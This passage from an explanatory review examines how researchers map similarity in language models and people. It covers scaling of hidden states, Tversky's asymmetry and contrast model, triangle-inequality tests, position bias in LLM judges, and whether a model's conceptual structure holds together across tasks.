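S = Σ(d̂ − d)² / Σd²

where d̂ is the distance between two projected hidden states. Unlike Kruskal's stress, it compares distances with a shape chosen in advance and has no square root, so Kruskal's grades do not apply. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, which is higher for a better fit. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| What the question is about | Best shape | Score | Next best | Score |
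|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in the year | Circle | 2.21 | Semicircle | 2.04 |
| Seasons in which the dates fall | Clusters | 6.42 | Semicircle | 6.29 |
| Lengths of time | Logarithmic line | 2.71 | Logarithmic semicircle | 1.80 |
| Dates of historical events | Semicircle | 2.07 | Logarithmic semicircle | 2.01 |

The best-fitting shape for a task was usually the same across eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For cities around the world, a sphere fitted best in all three models tested. The logarithmic line for lengths of time puts a day and a week about as far apart as a month and several months. This result may reflect the prompts rather than the models, because the researchers had spaced the lengths of time in the prompts roughly logarithmically.

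Several shapes often fitted almost equally well. Ordinary cross-validation could not always separate the best shape from the next few, so the researchers resampled the data 500 times. For nearly every task, the same shape consistently fitted best, though for the historical events it was only slightly better than the others. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several arrangements at once and use different ones for different tasks.

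The question also changed the arrangement of the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The prompts about dates and seasons contained the same kind of sentences, but the hidden states formed a circle when the model had to name the first person and clusters when it had to name the only person who did something in spring.

Ordinary scaling builds a map from the similarities alone, without assuming a circle. Supervised scaling starts from the correct dates and a circle that the researcher has chosen, then searches thousands of dimensions for two or three in which the hidden states fit that circle. Suppose the hidden states differ mostly by the people's names and only slightly by the dates. An ordinary map would group the prompts by name, while supervised scaling could still find an excellent circle of dates. A good fit therefore shows that the date information is available in circular form,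 but not that dates are the main source of similarity between the hidden states. Tests on new prompts guard against chance fits, as do comparisons with shuffled labels, which fitted much worse.

A clear shape in a model's internal representations does not guarantee that the model can use it. The Qwen and Gemma models also had well-formed arrangements, but only the instruction-tuned Llama models answered the questions better than chance. Even a model that answers correctly may not be using the circle. Deciding which of two dates comes first in a year requires placing January before December, but a circle puts them side by side.

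### Links or coordinates

A map assigns every item a position, but a model could instead store separate facts about pairs of items and combine them to answer a question. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested whether 11 open-weight models form a map or store separate facts when they read new relations. Each prompt stated two relations among three items, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and the model had to infer a third. The 14 settings included family trees, ages, heights, and places to the east or north of one another. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered well, even when random strings of letters replaced the names.

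If a model uses coordinates, it computes Carol's position in the family as it reads, and its hidden states for "Carol" reflect that she is two generations below Alice. If it uses links, those hidden states record only that Carol is Beth's daughter, and the model computes her position when asked.

To distinguish these possibilities, Qin and colleagues gave the model a second prompt, "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's sister. They then replaced hidden states from the first prompt with the matching ones for "has daughter Carol" from the second. If the model used coordinates, the new hidden states would carry Carol's position as a sister. If it used links, it would combine "Beth has daughter Carol" with the first prompt's "Alice has daughter Beth" and conclude that Carol is Alice's granddaughter.

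The models generally treated Carol as the granddaughter. Results were similar across models and kinds of relation, with exceptions mostly in family trees. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two prompts, Gemma 3 27B answered some questions as if it used coordinates and others as if it used links, although the hidden states were the same each time. The models therefore seem to rely mainly on links but sometimes also hold information that resembles a position.

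Another experiment shows that a model can store related facts separately. Qin and colleagues took some of the information that a model retrieves to produce Alice's name and replaced it with information from a prompt about someone called Daisy. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter but now named Daisy as Beth's mother, so no single family tree fits both answers.

Scaling would return coordinates even for a model that stored only links between people. Suppose a prompt states that Alice has three daughters, and the model judges how closely two people are related by counting the parent–child links between them. Alice is one link from each daughter, and the daughters are two links from each other. Nonmetric scaling can put the daughters at the corners of an equilateral triangle and Alice in the centre. Every mother–daughter distance is then shorter than every distance between sisters,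 so the stress is zero. The map fits perfectly even though the model had only the three links and a way of counting them.

This finding applies only to relations that a model has just read, in prompts with two statements and three items. Models may store what they learned in training differently. A real city's position, for example, can affect millions of the sentences a model trains on. The sphere that Tiblias and colleagues found suggests that hidden states contain something like coordinates for cities, but researchers have not yet run the same substitution test on knowledge learned in training.

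### Same answers, different similarities

Even if we knew a model's output for every input, we might not be able to tell how similar its hidden states are to one another. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for simple networks that multiply the input by one weight matrix to get a hidden layer, then multiply that layer by a second matrix to get the output. If we change the first matrix and adjust the second to cancel the effect, the similarities between hidden states can change while the output stays the same.

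Suppose that three words have the hidden states on the left. We multiply the first number of each by 10, and adjust the next layer so that it divides that number by 10 before using it:

| Word | Original | Stretched |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| B | (1, −1) | (10, −1) |
| C | (−1, 1) | (−10, 1) |

The network gives exactly the same outputs as before. But word A, which had a cosine of 0 with both B and C, is now almost identical to B (cosine 0.98) and nearly opposite to C (cosine −0.98). The RSA correlation between the two versions is only 0.51.

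Braun and colleagues showed that a network can give correct answers even when its hidden states are arranged in a shape unrelated to the task. They built a network that correctly placed items in a hierarchy, while its hidden states for those items formed the outline of an elephant. They then trained a more realistic network to recognise handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden layer into a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified any of the training images.

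Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden states and give different answers, because their later layers use them differently. So neither a match nor a mismatch in RSA proves what a model does. For instance, the correlation of 0.43 for forced choices may be low partly because later layers weight some dimensions more or less than a cosine does.

Arrangements like the elephants are possible but may not be common, because training probably does not produce arrangements at random. Braun and colleagues found that the task fixes the similarities in networks that are robust to small random changes in their weights. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs fixes them. Networks trained from small initial weights tend towards the constrained arrangements, and the strong agreement between Schiekiera and colleagues' eight models would be surprising if all arrangements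 were equally likely.

### What a causal test would require

As the first section explained, only an intervention can show that a model uses an arrangement. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest altering or removing parts of the hidden states and checking whether the forced-choice similarities shift as predicted. The model itself computes its answers from the altered hidden states, so a shift cannot be an artefact of a separately trained probe.

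Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the dimensions that supervised scaling had identified. On three tasks, Llama 3.2 3B became less accurate even when the noise affected only two of these dimensions. The same noise in randomly chosen dimensions had no detectable effect unless it covered about 100 or more. The model evidently depends on the information in those two dimensions, but it may not depend on the dates being arranged in a circle, because noise would reduce accuracy just as much if the model looked up each date in a list.

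A researcher could test whether the model represents dates as a circle by moving its hidden states around that circle. If it does, a quarter turn should make the model treat 10 January as about 10 April, and 10 November as about 10 February. If the dates lay on a line instead, the same shift would move 10 November past the end of the year, and we would not expect the model to treat it as February.

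A similar test would work for a map of cities. The researcher would use the map to predict the effect of moving Dallas to a new position, then change the hidden states for "Dallas" to match. If the model uses coordinates, its answers about the distance from Dallas to every other city should change by the predicted amounts. If it uses links, altering only the link between Dallas and Houston should leave its answer about Dallas and Chicago unchanged. The researcher should also ask the other geographical questions suggested in the previous section. If only the similarity ratings change, that would suggest the model uses the arrangement only for those ratings. Changing the hidden states by the same amount in random directions would show how much any change of that size disrupts the answers.

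A negative result would be harder to interpret, because models often store the same information in several places. Qin and colleagues found that about 1% of the stored entries were enough for a model to connect names with their places in a family, but at some stages of the search the remaining entries were also enough. In Tiblias and colleagues' experiment, later layers partly rebuilt the arrangement that the noise had disrupted. A researcher who removes one copy of a map and sees no change in the answers would have to look for other copies before concluding that the model does not use the map.

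## What happens when similarity is not symmetric?

Similarity judgments can depend on the order in which two things are compared. Most people would rather say that an ellipse is like a circle than that a circle is like an ellipse, and they may also give the first comparison a higher similarity rating. A map can't show this difference because it has only one distance for each pair of points, the same from Dallas to Chicago as from Chicago to Dallas. Ku and colleagues, who recommend similarity judgments for studying language models, acknowledge that psychologists have long disputed spatial maps for reasons like this.

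### Three rules that every distance obeys

Distances obey three rules, called the metric axioms:

- **Minimality:** d(a, b) ≥ d(a, a) = 0. Nothing is closer to an item than the item itself.
- **Symmetry:** d(a, b) = d(b, a).
- **The triangle inequality:** d(a, b) + d(b, c) ≥ d(a, c). A detour through b is never shorter than the direct route.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned all three metric axioms as descriptions of human judgment. Minimality implies that every item is equally similar to itself. But when people judge whether two stimuli are the same, they recognise some identical pairs more reliably than others. In some recognition experiments, they mistake an item for a particular other item more often than they identify it correctly. These violations rarely affect a map, because scaling normally uses only comparisons between different items.

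Tversky challenged the triangle inequality with an example based on one by William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Suppose someone rates these dissimilarities as 2, 3 and 9. The first two add up to 5, which is less than 9, so no map can reproduce these numbers. However, nonmetric scaling uses only their order, and adding 4 to each gives 6, 7 and 13, which fit on a straight line. Adding a large enough constant always makes the dissimilarities satisfy the inequality, so ranked judgments cannot show that it fails. But the constant also makes the distances more nearly equal, and many nearly equal distances require many dimensions.

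To test the inequality on ratings, a researcher has to assume how similarity depends on distance. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used a law proposed by Shepard, in which similarity is e^(−d). Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the inequality becomes

s(a, c) ≥ s(a, b) × s(b, c)

The ratings, which ran from 1 to 9, were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, ratings of 7, 7 and 2 become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.125. The third is too low because it is less than the product of the first two, which is about 0.56.

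Yearsley and colleagues gave 431 people triplets that seemed likely to violate the triangle inequality. Random ratings would violate it 25% of the time. People's ratings violated it significantly more often than that for 4 of 19 triplets of countries and 10 of 21 other triplets. The rate was 41% for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia and 59% for razor, knife and fork. When the researchers left out ratings that made a violation impossible, the result for countries was no longer significant. The violations seem real for some triplets, but the test depends on Shepard's law and treats ratings as exact amounts.

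In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality* (1982), Tversky and Gati added the assumption that distances along a straight line add up. They used house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and bar charts that differed in two clearly separate attributes. They hypothesized that two objects differing in both attributes seem less alike than the two separate differences would predict. If so, even city-block distance, which adds the two differences, underestimates how different the objects seem.

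### Comparisons in two directions

The best-known evidence against symmetry comes from experiments on countries, which Tversky and Gati describe in detail in *Studies of Similarity* (1978). In the statement "a is like b", a is the subject and b is the referent. The researchers chose 21 pairs in which one country was more prominent than the other, and asked 69 Israeli students which order they preferred for each comparison. For every pair, most students made the less prominent country the subject. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to China" and 3 preferred the reverse.

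Two other groups of 77 students rated the same pairs from 1 to 20, and the two groups saw the countries in each pair in opposite orders. The table gives the average ratings for five of the pairs.

| Prominent country | Other country | Prominent country is the subject | Other country is the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mexico | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| China | North Korea | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Soviet Union | Cuba | 11.5 | 12.2 |
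| Japan | Philippines | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| West Germany | Austria | 15.6 | 15.2 |

Across all 21 pairs, similarity ratings were 0.42 points higher on average when the less prominent country was the subject. When other students rated how different the countries were, the effect reversed as predicted, and ratings were 0.63 points higher on average when the more prominent country was the subject.

The same pattern appears in people's mistakes as well as their opinions. Tversky reanalysed Rothkopf's Morse code experiment, which included 555 pairs of signals of unequal length. In 336 of these pairs, listeners answered "same" more often when the shorter signal came first, and in 181 they did so more often when the longer signal came first. The average difference was 3.3 percentage points. In another experiment, two letters flashed on a screen, and people knew one of them in advance. They wrongly answered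 "same" 17.1% of the time when the known letter contained the other, as E contains F, and 12.4% when the other letter contained the known one.

### The contrast model

Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead of positions in a space. In the contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here A∩B is the set of features that items a and b share, A−B is the set that only a has, and B−A is the set that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky assumed that people concentrate on the subject of a comparison, so the subject's distinctive features count for more than the referent's (α > β).

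Suppose that North Korea and China share features with a total salience of 4, that North Korea's distinctive features have a salience of 1 and China's have 5, and that θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Then

- North Korea to China: 4 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.2
- China to North Korea: 4 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2

China has many features that North Korea lacks, and these features reduce similarity more when China is the subject. The asymmetry disappears if both countries have equally salient distinctive features, or if α and β are equal. Tversky expected equal weights when someone asks how similar two things are "to each other", because neither is then the subject. With both weights at 0.5, the similarity in the example is 1.0 in each direction.

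To test the role of features, Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of 12 vehicles while another 40 listed the characteristics of each. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of features two vehicles shared and at −0.36 with the number that only one of them had. The features mattered, but counting them left much of the variation unexplained. Yearsley and colleagues also object that the weights in Tversky's model are adjusted after the fact to accommodate violations of the metric axioms.

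*Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) gives a version of the model's formula that a neural network can learn.

### How large the human effect is

Other psychologists have struggled to reproduce the asymmetry in ratings. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) had 84 students rate pairs of countries and animals from 1 to 9. In the condition closest to Tversky's, country pairs averaged 5.48 when the prominent country was the referent and 5.39 when it was the subject, but the difference was not reliable. A second experiment, with 261 students and 30 more varied pairs, also found no systematic asymmetry.

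An asymmetry appeared only when each person rated both directions, one right after the other. The average ratings for the two directions were 4.22 and 3.97, and 9 of the 12 pairs differed in the predicted direction. Aguilar and Medin point out that this is about the same proportion as in Tversky's own data, where 15 of 21 pairs did. They also used the same materials to repeat an experiment in which another team had found an asymmetry, and they found a difference of less than a tenth of a point.

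Even if we accept the original figures, averaging the two directions would hardly change a map of the 21 pairs. Their ratings range from about 3.4 to 17, and the direction of comparison accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The experiments are therefore much better evidence against a theory of how people compare things than against using a map to summarise their ratings. We can't assume the effect is as small in a language model, or in other data such as word associations.

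### A map with one extra number per item

Psychologists who favoured spatial models replied that a map can coexist with asymmetric judgments if items also have properties of their own. In 1978, Carol Krumhansl proposed that two items seem less alike when they lie in a crowded part of the space. In this distance-density model, the judged dissimilarity is

D(a, b) = d(a, b) + uδ(a) + vδ(b)

where d is the ordinary distance, δ measures how many other items are nearby, and u and v are weights. Suppose that China and North Korea are 3 units apart, with a density of 4 around China and 1 around North Korea, and that u = 0.5 and v = 0.2. The dissimilarity is 5.2 from China to North Korea but 4.3 from North Korea to China.

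Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries come from biases attached to single items, such as how salient or memorable they are, rather than from the relation between two items. On this account, a rating is the sum of a symmetric similarity, a bias for the subject and a bias for the referent. A map can represent the symmetric similarity, and a separate list of numbers can represent the biases.

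The contrast model turns out to have the same form if the salience of separate features simply adds up. The salience of a's distinctive features is then f(A) − f(A∩B), and substituting this into the formula gives

s(a, b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

The first term is the same in both directions, and each of the others depends on only one item. For North Korea and China, whose total saliences are 5 and 9, the formula gives 2 × 4 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 9 = 2.2, as before. The difference between the two directions is (α − β)(f(B) − f(A)), or 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

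All three accounts therefore predict that asymmetries add up. If the rating from a to b is 2 points higher than its reverse, and the rating from b to c is 3 points higher than its reverse, then the rating from a to c should be 5 points higher than its reverse. Asymmetries that follow this rule are compatible with a spatial arrangement. A cycle in which the ratings for a→b, b→c and c→a are all higher than their reverses contradicts all three accounts.

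The accounts differ in which items should affect asymmetry most. In Krumhansl's account, these are items with many close neighbours, so adding more East Asian countries to the list might change the asymmetry between China and North Korea. In the contrast model, they are the items with the most salient features. Unless Nosofsky's biases are measured independently, they only restate the data. In their second experiment, Aguilar and Medin tried three measures of prominence, which together explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in how similarity ratings differed by direction.

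In Krumhansl's model, people can also judge similarity within only part of the space, such as politics when comparing Cuba and Russia, which could explain violations of the triangle inequality. Yearsley and colleagues object that the model doesn't specify when people do this or which part they use.

### What averaging removes

Most scaling programs require a symmetric table, so researchers usually average the two directions. Suppose a model rates North Korea's similarity to China at 70 out of 100 and China's similarity to North Korea at 50. The average is 60, the same as for a pair rated 60 both ways. Stress does not measure this difference, because the program receives only the averages. The map could have a stress of zero even if the two ratings differed by 20 points for every pair.

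A better approach is to separate the two kinds of information and examine both. Any square table M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and a skew-symmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, where Mᵀ is the table with its rows and columns exchanged. The symmetric part contains the average of each pair's two values, and the skew-symmetric part contains half their difference, positive in one direction and negative in the other. For the pair above, the parts are 60 and ±10.

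Here is a complete example with three countries, in which each row is the subject and each column the referent:

| Rating | China | North Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | – | 50 | 40 |
| North Korea | 70 | – | 47 |
| Vietnam | 56 | 43 | – |

The averages are 60 for China and North Korea, 48 for China and Vietnam, and 45 for North Korea and Vietnam. The skew-symmetric part is:

| Half-difference | China | North Korea | Vietnam | Row average |
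|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 | −10 | −8 | −6 |
| North Korea | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Vietnam | 8 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The squared deviations of the six ratings from their average add up to 588. The symmetric part accounts for 252 of this and the skew-symmetric part for 336, or 57%. An ordinary map of these countries would leave out more than half of the variation in the ratings, however low its stress. The calculation takes one line of code, so researchers who collect judgments in both orders have little reason to omit it.

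Asymmetric MDS methods represent both the averages and the half-differences. The simplest maps the averages and adds a score for each item. Here the row averages can serve as the scores, because subtracting one from another recovers every half-difference exactly. For example, North Korea minus China is 4 − (−6) = 10. One could draw the scores as heights on the map, so that ratings are higher when the comparison runs downhill, as it does from North Korea to China.

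Scores of this kind cannot represent circular asymmetries. If a→b, b→c and c→a were each 10 points above the average of the two directions for that pair, every row average would be zero. Other methods can represent this pattern, including one developed by the statistician John Gower. It places the items in a separate plane, where the asymmetry between two items corresponds to the area of the triangle they form with the origin. Items that are close together in this plane are not necessarily similar.

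### Items that are close to too many others

A prominent item can be impossible to map accurately even when judgments are symmetric. Suppose a list contains 20 fruits and the word "fruit", and a model rates each fruit as more similar to "fruit" than to any other item. "Fruit" is then the nearest neighbour of 20 items, but a point on a flat map can be the nearest neighbour of at most five others, ignoring ties. If lemon and banana are both closer to "fruit" than to each other, the lines from "fruit" to each of them must be more than 60° apart, and only five such lines fit around a point. The limit is two neighbours in one dimension and 12 in three.

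In 1986, Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson used this idea to examine a large collection of published similarity data. Maps generally worked for perceptual items such as colours and sounds but often failed for concepts, and they did worst on lists that included the name of a category.

You can easily detect the problem by counting how often each item is another item's nearest neighbour. In *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, Tversky, Rinott and Newman use the average of the squared counts to measure how far a set of points depends on a few central ones, and suggest it as a check on scaling. The counts always average 1, because every item has one nearest neighbour. In the example, "fruit" has a count of 20, its own nearest neighbour has a count of 1 and the other 19 fruits have counts of zero, so the average square is 401/21, or about 19. On a flat map, the average square cannot exceed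 5.

These judgments don't violate any metric axiom. In 19 dimensions, all 20 fruits could be equally far from "fruit" and farther from one another. A model's hidden states have thousands of dimensions and could contain this arrangement. But a two-dimensional map of the answers would have to put some fruits closer to each other than to "fruit". The researcher can leave category names out of the list or show them in a tree.

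### Models rating pairs of countries

In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the countries experiment with eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They used the original 21 pairs and ran each model at four temperatures with three wordings, for a total of 96 settings. For each setting, they tested whether ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first. They also put both orders in a single prompt and required that the two sets of ratings not differ significantly.

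The paper's text reports nine settings that met both conditions, although its table lists eight. If the 96 tests were independent, about five would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and eight or more would be significant about one time in ten. The tests share models and countries, which makes clusters of chance results more likely. GPT-4 met the conditions at only one temperature and with only one wording.

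The details also fit Tversky's explanation poorly. Three of the eight listed settings asked "how similar are" the two countries, which has no subject or referent, so the contrast model predicts no asymmetry there. The requirement of equal ratings in a single prompt is also questionable. The researchers expected people to give the same rating in both directions if they saw them together, but Aguilar and Medin's participants gave different ratings only when they saw both directions together.

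The experiment provides little evidence about current models, which are several generations newer. A repeat of it should use new pairs, because Tversky's countries appear in many textbooks and a model may have learned the expected result from those books.

Word associations are another place to look for direction. Tversky notes that people are more likely to answer "tiger" to "leopard" than "leopard" to "tiger". Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, measured such differences as

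log P(b | a) − log P(a | b)

where P(b | a) is the probability of b given a. If "leopard" leads to "tiger" 30% of the time and "tiger" leads to "leopard" 10% of the time, the result is log 3, or about 1.1. For people, Zhang and colleagues took the probabilities from three large collections of word associations. For BERT, they hid one word of a pair in many Wikipedia passages containing both and recorded the probability BERT gave it. BERT reproduced the direction of human associations well, although it did poorly on ordinary similarity.

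Researchers who turn associations into a similarity matrix usually lose the direction of each association. Schiekiera and colleagues counted two cues as similar if they produced the same answers, which is a symmetric measure, as is the cosine between two hidden states. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) found that people's judgments of how alike two relations are can violate both symmetry and the triangle inequality, and that cosines between word vectors cannot reproduce this. A model's answers may therefore fail to match its hidden states because the researcher compared directional answers with a symmetric measure.

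### Position bias

A model's answer can also depend on where an item appears in the prompt, regardless of what the item is. Researchers have mostly studied this position bias in models that judge which of two answers is better. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared responses containing advertisements. Their inconsistency rate averaged 31.4%, and the lowest was 24.4%.

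These figures combine position bias with random variation between repeated answers. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) separates the two in a task closer to rating similarity, in which a model judged whether two research hypotheses were the same or different. Repeating the question exactly at temperature 0 changed none of 180 decisions, while reversing the order of the hypotheses changed five (3%). On another set of pairs, reversing the order changed seven decisions under each of three prompts, but the pairs that changed under the prompt without detailed criteria did not change under the other two. If the hypotheses themselves had caused the asymmetry, the same pairs should have changed under every prompt, so the changed pairs were more likely borderline cases.

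Larger models are generally less sensitive to position. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions among four positions. When models answered directly without examples, accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points for a small Qwen3 model and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 was asked to reason step by step, its accuracy still varied by 3.6 points in English, but by 20.8 points with the same prompt in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 was nearly unaffected by position when it could reason at length before answering.

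*MM-OPERA* (2025) tested how well models find associations between two images. Reversing the images left GPT-4o's score unchanged in 69% of 400 cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro's in 40%. These rates may not carry over to similarity ratings, but an asymmetry of a few points in a similarity matrix could easily come from chance or the order in which the items were presented.

### Holding the roles fixed

Swapping two names in the usual question changes two things at once. In "How similar is North Korea to China?", North Korea is both the subject and the first country mentioned. In the reversed question, China is both. English allows us to separate these, because "How similar to China is North Korea?" mentions China first but keeps North Korea as the subject. A researcher can therefore ask four questions about each pair. Suppose that a model gives these ratings:

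| | North Korea mentioned first | China mentioned first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea is the subject | 70 | 62 | 66 |
| China is the subject | 58 | 50 | 54 |
| Average | 64 | 56 | |

The usual comparison is between 70 and 50, a difference of 20 points. Which country is the subject accounts for 12 of those points (66 − 54), and which country comes first accounts for the other 8 (64 − 56). If the ratings had depended only on word order, both rows would have been the same.

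Some further checks make the result easier to interpret:

1. Repeat each question exactly, to measure how much the ratings vary by chance.
2. Ask how similar the two countries are "to each other", in both orders. Any difference must come from word order or chance, because neither country is the subject.
3. Ask how different the countries are. A real asymmetry should reverse, as it did for Tversky and Gati's students. A model that simply gives higher numbers when North Korea is the subject will do so for both questions.
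4. Use several wordings, and check that the same pairs are asymmetric in each.
5. Measure prominence separately, for example by asking which country is better known, and decide in advance which direction should get the higher rating.

Choices among three items need a different test, because an odd-one-out question has no subject or referent and so cannot reveal this kind of asymmetry. A question that asks which of two items is more like a third, the anchor, can reveal it. Suppose a model's answers are that North Korea is more like China than like Russia, Russia is more like North Korea than like China, and China is more like Russia than like North Korea. If distances are symmetric, the first answer makes North Korea–China shorter than North Korea–Russia, the second makes North Korea–Russia shorter than China–Russia, and the third makes China–Russia shorter than North Korea–China, so no map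 can satisfy all three.

Only two of the eight possible sets of answers are contradictory in this way, so a model that answered at random would look consistent with symmetry three-quarters of the time. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) provides an index that accounts for this chance rate and for noise in repeated choices. It also warns that every triplet can pass the test separately even if no symmetric set of distances fits them all.

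If the asymmetry comes only from word order, averaging the two orders corrects it. If it depends on which item is the subject, the researcher should try to explain it with one score per item, which for 20 items means accounting for 190 half-differences with 19 independent numbers. If the scores account for nearly all of the asymmetry beyond chance, the researcher can publish them beside the map, and they may show which items the model treats as standards of comparison. If large circular asymmetries remain, the model's judgments contain directional relations that neither the map nor the scores can represent, so the researcher should publish the full table.

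## When does a well-fitting map mislead?

A researcher can easily detect asymmetry by asking about each pair in both orders and comparing the raw ratings. But a map can also mislead when the judgments are symmetric and the stress is low. The judge may have compared different pairs in different respects, the judgments may form a tree instead of a space, or the map may show an average that matches none of the individual answers.

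### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity is empty until someone says in what respect two things are alike. If Mary says that John is like Bill, we learn little until she adds that both are keen chess players, and once we know that, calling them alike adds nothing. Any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others, so their similarity depends on which properties matter.

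Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that similarity is flexible but argue that the process of comparison determines, in systematic ways, which respects count. For example, people judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when they think of them as pets. In one experiment, when each person saw only one pair of words, "sunrise" and "sunset" were rated less similar than "sunrise" and "sunbeam". When both pairs appeared together, the order reversed. Seeing "sunrise" and "sunset" alone draws attention to their opposite times of day, while adding "sunbeam" makes the many things they share more noticeable. A researcher may therefore get a different map by asking about one pair at a time than by showing several words together.

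The respects can even change from one choice to the next. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, had 58 students choose which of two wedge shapes was more like a target. The wedges varied in angle, size and hue. In a typical set, the three wedges differed from the target by these numbers of steps:

| Wedge | Angle | Size | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
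| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Each wedge is six steps from the target in total, so a map with these three dimensions would predict that the two options in any pair are equally likely to be chosen. Many students instead chose by the dimension on which the two options differed most. They chose B over A for its angle, C over B for its hue, and A over C for its size. No map can reproduce these choices, because B would have to be closer to the target than A, C closer than B, and A closer than C. The target is the same each time, so asymmetry cannot explain the cycle.

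Of the 58 students, 33 showed a cycle in one direction or the other, compared with about 15 expected by chance. The cycles were statistically significant for 22 students. The researchers had adjusted the wedges for each student until all three dimensions mattered about equally. They found no cycles in pilot tests without this adjustment, so cycles may be rare when one dimension dominates.

Across all trials, students chose A, B and C almost equally often. If a researcher turned those totals into similarities, scaling would put all three wedges at the same distance from the target. The map would fit those similarities perfectly but wouldn't show the cycle.

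### Mixed respects in language models

A language model has to treat the digits 911 sometimes as a quantity and sometimes as a label. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) had six models rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances chosen in advance: the difference in numerical size, on a roughly logarithmic scale, and edit distance, the number of digits that must change to turn one number into the other. In some prompts, they marked the numbers with programming notation, either int() for a quantity or str() for a string of characters. The table gives the average share of variance that each distance explained alone.

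| Prompt | Numerical size | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 61% | 21% |
| int() | 65% | 16% |
| str() | 41% | 31% |

The labels changed how much edit distance and numerical size each influenced the ratings, but did not remove either influence. A practical question could have a much larger effect. The researchers told models that they needed a concentration of 785 parts per million and could choose between test tubes containing 685 and 791. The first differs from the target by only one digit, but the second is closer in value. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly in 37% of such questions, and GPT-4o in 0.02%. Yet edit distance explained 36% of the variance in GPT-4o's unlabelled ratings, nearly as much as numerical size (43%). Someone who saw only a map of those ratings would expect GPT-4o to make many more mistakes.

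When a prompt doesn't say in what respect to compare items, the model's answers reflect a default. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, tested three models on 46 round objects, some fruits and vegetables and the rest manufactured. When the prompt asked only which item was "most similar", the models' maps correlated at 0.71 to 0.79 with a human map based on kind, and at 0.50 to 0.57 with one based on size. The models were therefore judging similarity mostly by kind. The remedy is to name the respect in the prompt and draw a separate map for each one. The map from the neutral prompt is still useful as evidence of the model's defaults.

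Language models also produce cycles, though researchers have mostly looked for them in preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models on judging which of two long answers was better, and reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) links cycles in relevance judgments to queries for which a document can be relevant in several valid ways. This resembles how the students switched between angle, size and hue.

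### Does a model keep the same structure across tasks?

If a model has a single arrangement of concepts, different tasks should reveal much the same map. Siddharth Suresh and colleagues tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. They estimated how people and models arrange these items using three tasks: listing features, choosing which of two items is more like a third, and rating similarity on a seven-point scale.

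After Procrustes alignment, the squared correlations between people's arrangements were 0.96 for features and choices, 0.84 for features and ratings, and 0.72 for choices and ratings. The arrangements agreed even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the choices and ratings came from Americans. GPT-3's ratings accounted for less than half of the variance in the arrangements from its features and choices. Asking models to reason step by step improved agreement between tasks for only some models, and never to the level found in people.

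These figures may exaggerate the difference. The human maps mainly separate animals from tools, so they would agree closely even if all their finer details differed. The human ratings also averaged ten people's answers, which removes much of the noise. A model's ratings can be noisy. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), models scored the similarity of the same pairs of documents twice, and gave identical scores for only 19% to 70% of them, depending on the model. Before concluding that two tasks reveal different structures, a researcher should check how consistent each task's results are when it is repeated.

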